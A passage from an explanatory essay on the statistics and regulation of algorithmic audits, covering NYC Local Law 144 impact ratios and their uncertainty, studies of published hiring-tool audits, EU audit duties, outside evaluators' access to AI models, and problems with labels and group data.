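If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Employers may use a very different cut-off. Suppose men's and women's scores are normally distributed with the same median, but the standard deviation is 1 for men and 0.8 for women. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score at least 1.645 above the median, it interviews 5% of the men and 2% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.4.

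The data must normally come from the tool's past use, and employers may pool it. If there is too little of this data for a "statistically significant" audit, they may use test data instead. The rule does not define "statistically significant" or require a confidence interval. In its examples, six months of one agency's data is too little and three years of one employer's data is enough, but neither example gives the number of applicants.

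### The uncertainty of an impact ratio

In one of the rule's examples, a tool assessed 2,571 applicants of known race and sex. It selected 215 of 412 white men, the group with the highest selection rate, and 7 of 17 Native American women. The women's impact ratio is 0.789, just below four-fifths. Selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

The usual confidence interval for a ratio uses its logarithm, whose standard error here is

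√(1/7 − 1/17 + 1/215 − 1/412) ≈ 0.294.

To get a 95% interval, the auditor divides and multiplies the ratio by exp(1.96 × 0.294), or about 1.78. The interval runs from 0.44 to 1.40. The tool might therefore select these women at less than half the rate of white men, or it might favour them. (The formula is a large-sample approximation, so even this wide interval is rough.)

Suppose the tool selected half of the 412 white men and half of a smaller group. The smaller group would need about 95 members for the confidence interval to exclude ratios below 0.8. Four of the 14 combinations of race and sex in the example have fewer. The auditor may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate.

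A tiny group can also distort every other group's ratio, because each group is compared with the one that has the highest observed rate. Another of the rule's examples has 168 applicants, including two groups of four people. If everyone had a 50% chance of scoring above the median, there would be about a 53% chance that three or more people did so in at least one of these two groups. The highest rate would then be at least 75%, and a group with a rate of 50% would have a ratio of at most 0.67, although the tool treated everyone alike. Each group of four makes up 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor could not exclude it.

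### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Of these, 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants, and several were missing this information for more than half.

To find out how much this could matter, they assumed that every applicant whose group was unknown belonged to the same group. If a group has *a* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants have no known group, then the group's selection rate must lie between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). In the rule's first example, *x* is 250, and the tool selected 170 of the 390 applicants known to be Black, for a ratio of 0.84. If the other groups' selection rates stay the same, the ratio could be anywhere between 0.51 and 1.27.

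By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues distributed the applicants with missing information among the groups in proportion to the known applicants. Unlike sampling error, this uncertainty does not shrink as the number of applicants grows, unless the share with missing information also falls.

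Three-quarters of the audit reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Some of the test data consisted of randomly generated scores, which can't show anything about how the tool treats people.

Pooling data across employers can hide one employer's results. Suppose 20 employers of equal size use the same tool, and the impact ratio is 1 at 19 of them and 0.5 at the other. If the most selected group has the same selection rate everywhere, the pooled ratio is 0.975, and all 20 employers could publish this figure. Readers of real audits often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Some employers also appeared to have published identical results from one analysis, so a reader who counted them separately would overestimate the evidence.

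Just over half of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit can cover 14 combinations of race and sex, some with very few people, so some of these low ratios could be due to chance. Without confidence intervals, readers can't easily tell which ones.

### Who publishes an audit, and who checks it

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices employers must give job applicants.

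The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same model and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them.

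Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers may be more willing to publish favourable results. If so, the published ratios come from a biased sample of the tools in use, and collecting more published ratios would not remove the bias.

Enforcement has been weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached DCWP.

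DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts audits under the law. It declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. However, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division, and is paying more attention to algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement could produce more audits and fewer mistakes, but the current rule would still not require a confidence interval.

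### Audit duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies most models that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Providers of these systems must carry out a conformity assessment, which covers data quality, accuracy and human oversight, among other things. They do this assessment themselves, without an outside auditor. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify a tolerance or a failure probability. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

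Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their providers. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, so it does not have to rely on the provider's own tests.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks of its recommendation systems. The conclusions must have a "reasonable level of assurance". This term from financial auditing describes the strength of evidence behind a professional judgement and does not correspond to any particular value of δ.

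### Outside assessors and the limits of black-box access

Some AI companies now let outsiders do much more than submit queries. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

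OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Such access could help an assessor establish facts that querying the model cannot, such as how staff responded to a warning. It could also support a statistical guarantee if the assessor drew a random sample of the model's real use and could reliably judge each case. But if six assessors simply observe the company from the inside and see no misbehaviour by the model, their observations don't bound how often it misbehaves, because nobody knows how likely they were to notice.

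In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need access to more than a model's outputs. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, examine the model's internal computation, or train the model further to reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not. Auditors can also use documentation to decide where to look for problems. Providers worry that wider access could leak their weights, but Casper and colleagues say auditors could work through a secure interface or on the provider's premises.

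The theorems support this argument more for some questions than for others. To estimate an approval gap, an auditor needs random cases and honest answers but not the weights. Access to the weights matters much more for rare or hidden faults, which random queries are likely to miss. Even with this access, an auditor may not find them, because a search guided by the weights is a heuristic. The methods that can prove a fault's absence work mainly on small networks.

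### The theorems' assumptions in practice

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) observes that most algorithmic audits examine a system's general properties without considering the conditions in which it will operate. Khlaaf recommends describing these conditions in advance, as engineers do for self-driving cars. Such a description would help define an audit distribution, but the auditor would also need to know how common each condition is.

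Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish information a provider discloses, which the auditor has to trust, from access that lets the auditor run experiments and check the disclosures. They also note that the more than 20 ways to measure a machine learning system's quality often contradict each other.

An auditor needs regular measurements to notice when a gap changes. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 open-source projects that had shown some concern for responsible AI. Only 118 of 5,733 calls to specialised software libraries concerned fairness, and developers did not routinely log fairness measures.

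| Assumption | How an audit can meet it | How real audits break it |
|---|---|---|
| Known population | Use records of the employer's own applicants | Pool other employers' data, or invent test data |
| Independent cases | Draw different people at random | Count several applications by one person as separate cases |
| True labels | Choose a measure that needs none, such as the impact ratio | Lack outcomes for refused applicants, or use arrests in place of crimes |
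| Known group membership | Ask applicants for their race and sex | Leave out applicants whose group is unknown |
| Honest answers | Draw from a complete record of real decisions | Let the provider choose the records, or rely on its documents |
| Stable model | Identify the version and repeat the audit after each change | Accept a year-old result without a version number |
| Agreed measure | Specify the calculation in law | Measure scores above the median when the employer uses another cut-off |

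### Wrong labels and unknown groups

An audit can miss a model's bias if the labels it uses have the same bias. Suppose men and women are equally good at a job, but managers rate 60% of the men and 40% of the women as good employees. An employer trains a hiring tool on these ratings, and the tool reproduces them exactly. If the auditor uses the same ratings as labels, the tool will have an error rate of zero and no equal opportunity gap, because it selects exactly the people with good ratings. The impact ratio compares selection rates without using labels, so it would still reveal the difference, at 0.67 (40% divided by 60%).

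Wrong labels affect some measures more than others. Suppose the lender's records wrongly show a default for 10% of the repayers in group B, chosen at random, and are correct for group A. The measured approval rate among group B's repayers will still be 60%, so the equal opportunity gap is unaffected. But the mislabeled repayers now count as non-repayers, which raises the measured approval rate among group B's non-repayers from 10% to 13.1%. The rate in group A is 12.5%, so the lender will seem to approve non-repayers more often in group B, when it actually approves them less often.

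An auditor who can justify a limit on the share of wrong labels can still give a weaker guarantee. If at most 5% of the labels are wrong, the true error rate differs from the measured one by at most 5 percentage points plus the sampling error. A small set of trusted labels can narrow this margin, but sometimes no trusted labels exist. Criminal records, for example, show who was arrested or charged, and checking them won't reveal crimes that the police never discovered.

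Legal limits are part of the reason auditors may not know people's group membership. American lenders generally may not ask about race when people apply for most loans other than mortgages. An auditor can infer race from names and addresses, but mistakes make the groups' approval rates look more alike. If the groups are equally large and the auditor assigns 10% of each to the wrong one, the lender's approval rates of 50% and 30% will be measured as 48% and 32%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 16. An auditor who knows the rate of mistakes can correct for this by dividing the measured gap by 0.8, as long as the mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

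### Which measure should count?

Even with perfect data, people could disagree about what the auditor should measure. If a tool selects 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above four-fifths, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

American law also does not treat every disparity as discrimination. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, defends the Civil Rights Act's "disparate impact" provisions, which the Trump administration is attacking. These provisions cover employment practices that create unfair barriers for a group. Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces the law, argues that the central question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. An impact ratio can give auditors a reason to check this, but it is not enough to settle the question. A tool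 with a ratio of 0.7 might measure a necessary skill, while a tool that picked candidates at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample and measure nothing relevant.

### The case for partial assurance

Incomplete audits can still be useful. Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 but acknowledge that it has increased public information about hiring tools and created a market for auditors. Benbouzid and colleagues argue that even internal audits encourage a company to document its data, models and risks, which makes its systems easier to examine later.

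The published figures also let others test how much a conclusion depends on a doubtful assumption. In the analysis by Gerchick and colleagues, 30% of the impact ratios would have stayed at or above 0.8 even if every applicant whose group was unknown had belonged to the group being compared against the reference group. This calculation keeps the reference group's selection rate fixed. If the tool selected some applicants of unknown group who belonged to the reference group, that group's rate would be higher, and a ratio could still fall below 0.8. The results are also subject to sampling error. An auditor could report this kind of check alongside each estimate.

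People may mistake a partial result for a complete one. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the size of each group or the number of applicants with missing information. One auditor gave tools passing marks even when most applicants' group membership was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this firm in which a tool had failed any part. Partial assurance is therefore most useful when the auditor publishes its assumptions and reports what data were missing along with the result.

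### Which gaps could money or legal access close?

Many of the failures in the table have known remedies. New York City could require confidence intervals with almost no extra work for auditors, who already have the numbers needed to calculate them. It could also require auditors to use each employer's actual cut-off and draw cases from a complete record of that employer's decisions. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that regulators keep a public archive of audits, and that each audit include the tool's version number and the dates of its data.

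Other remedies are expensive but possible. The lender could lend to a random sample of refused applicants to learn whether such applicants would repay. In the invented population, only 26% of refused applicants would repay, so 1,000 such loans would lead to about 740 defaults. A smaller experiment would cost less but give a less precise estimate.

Closing some gaps requires new theorems. Searching for harmed subgroups would remain hard in the worst case even with more data, so auditors need methods that provably work on the kinds of data they encounter. For labels that nobody can observe, they need bounds based on assumptions they can defend. An AI agent that takes many actions in a row poses a further problem, because each action can change the situations it meets next. The standard sampling bounds could apply to whole tasks drawn at random, but not to the individual actions, which are not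 independent. A sample of today's tasks also would not establish how the agent will behave when users give it different ones.

Measures of fairness can conflict, and neither money nor mathematics can settle which one should apply, so legislators, courts or regulators have to decide which disparities matter most.
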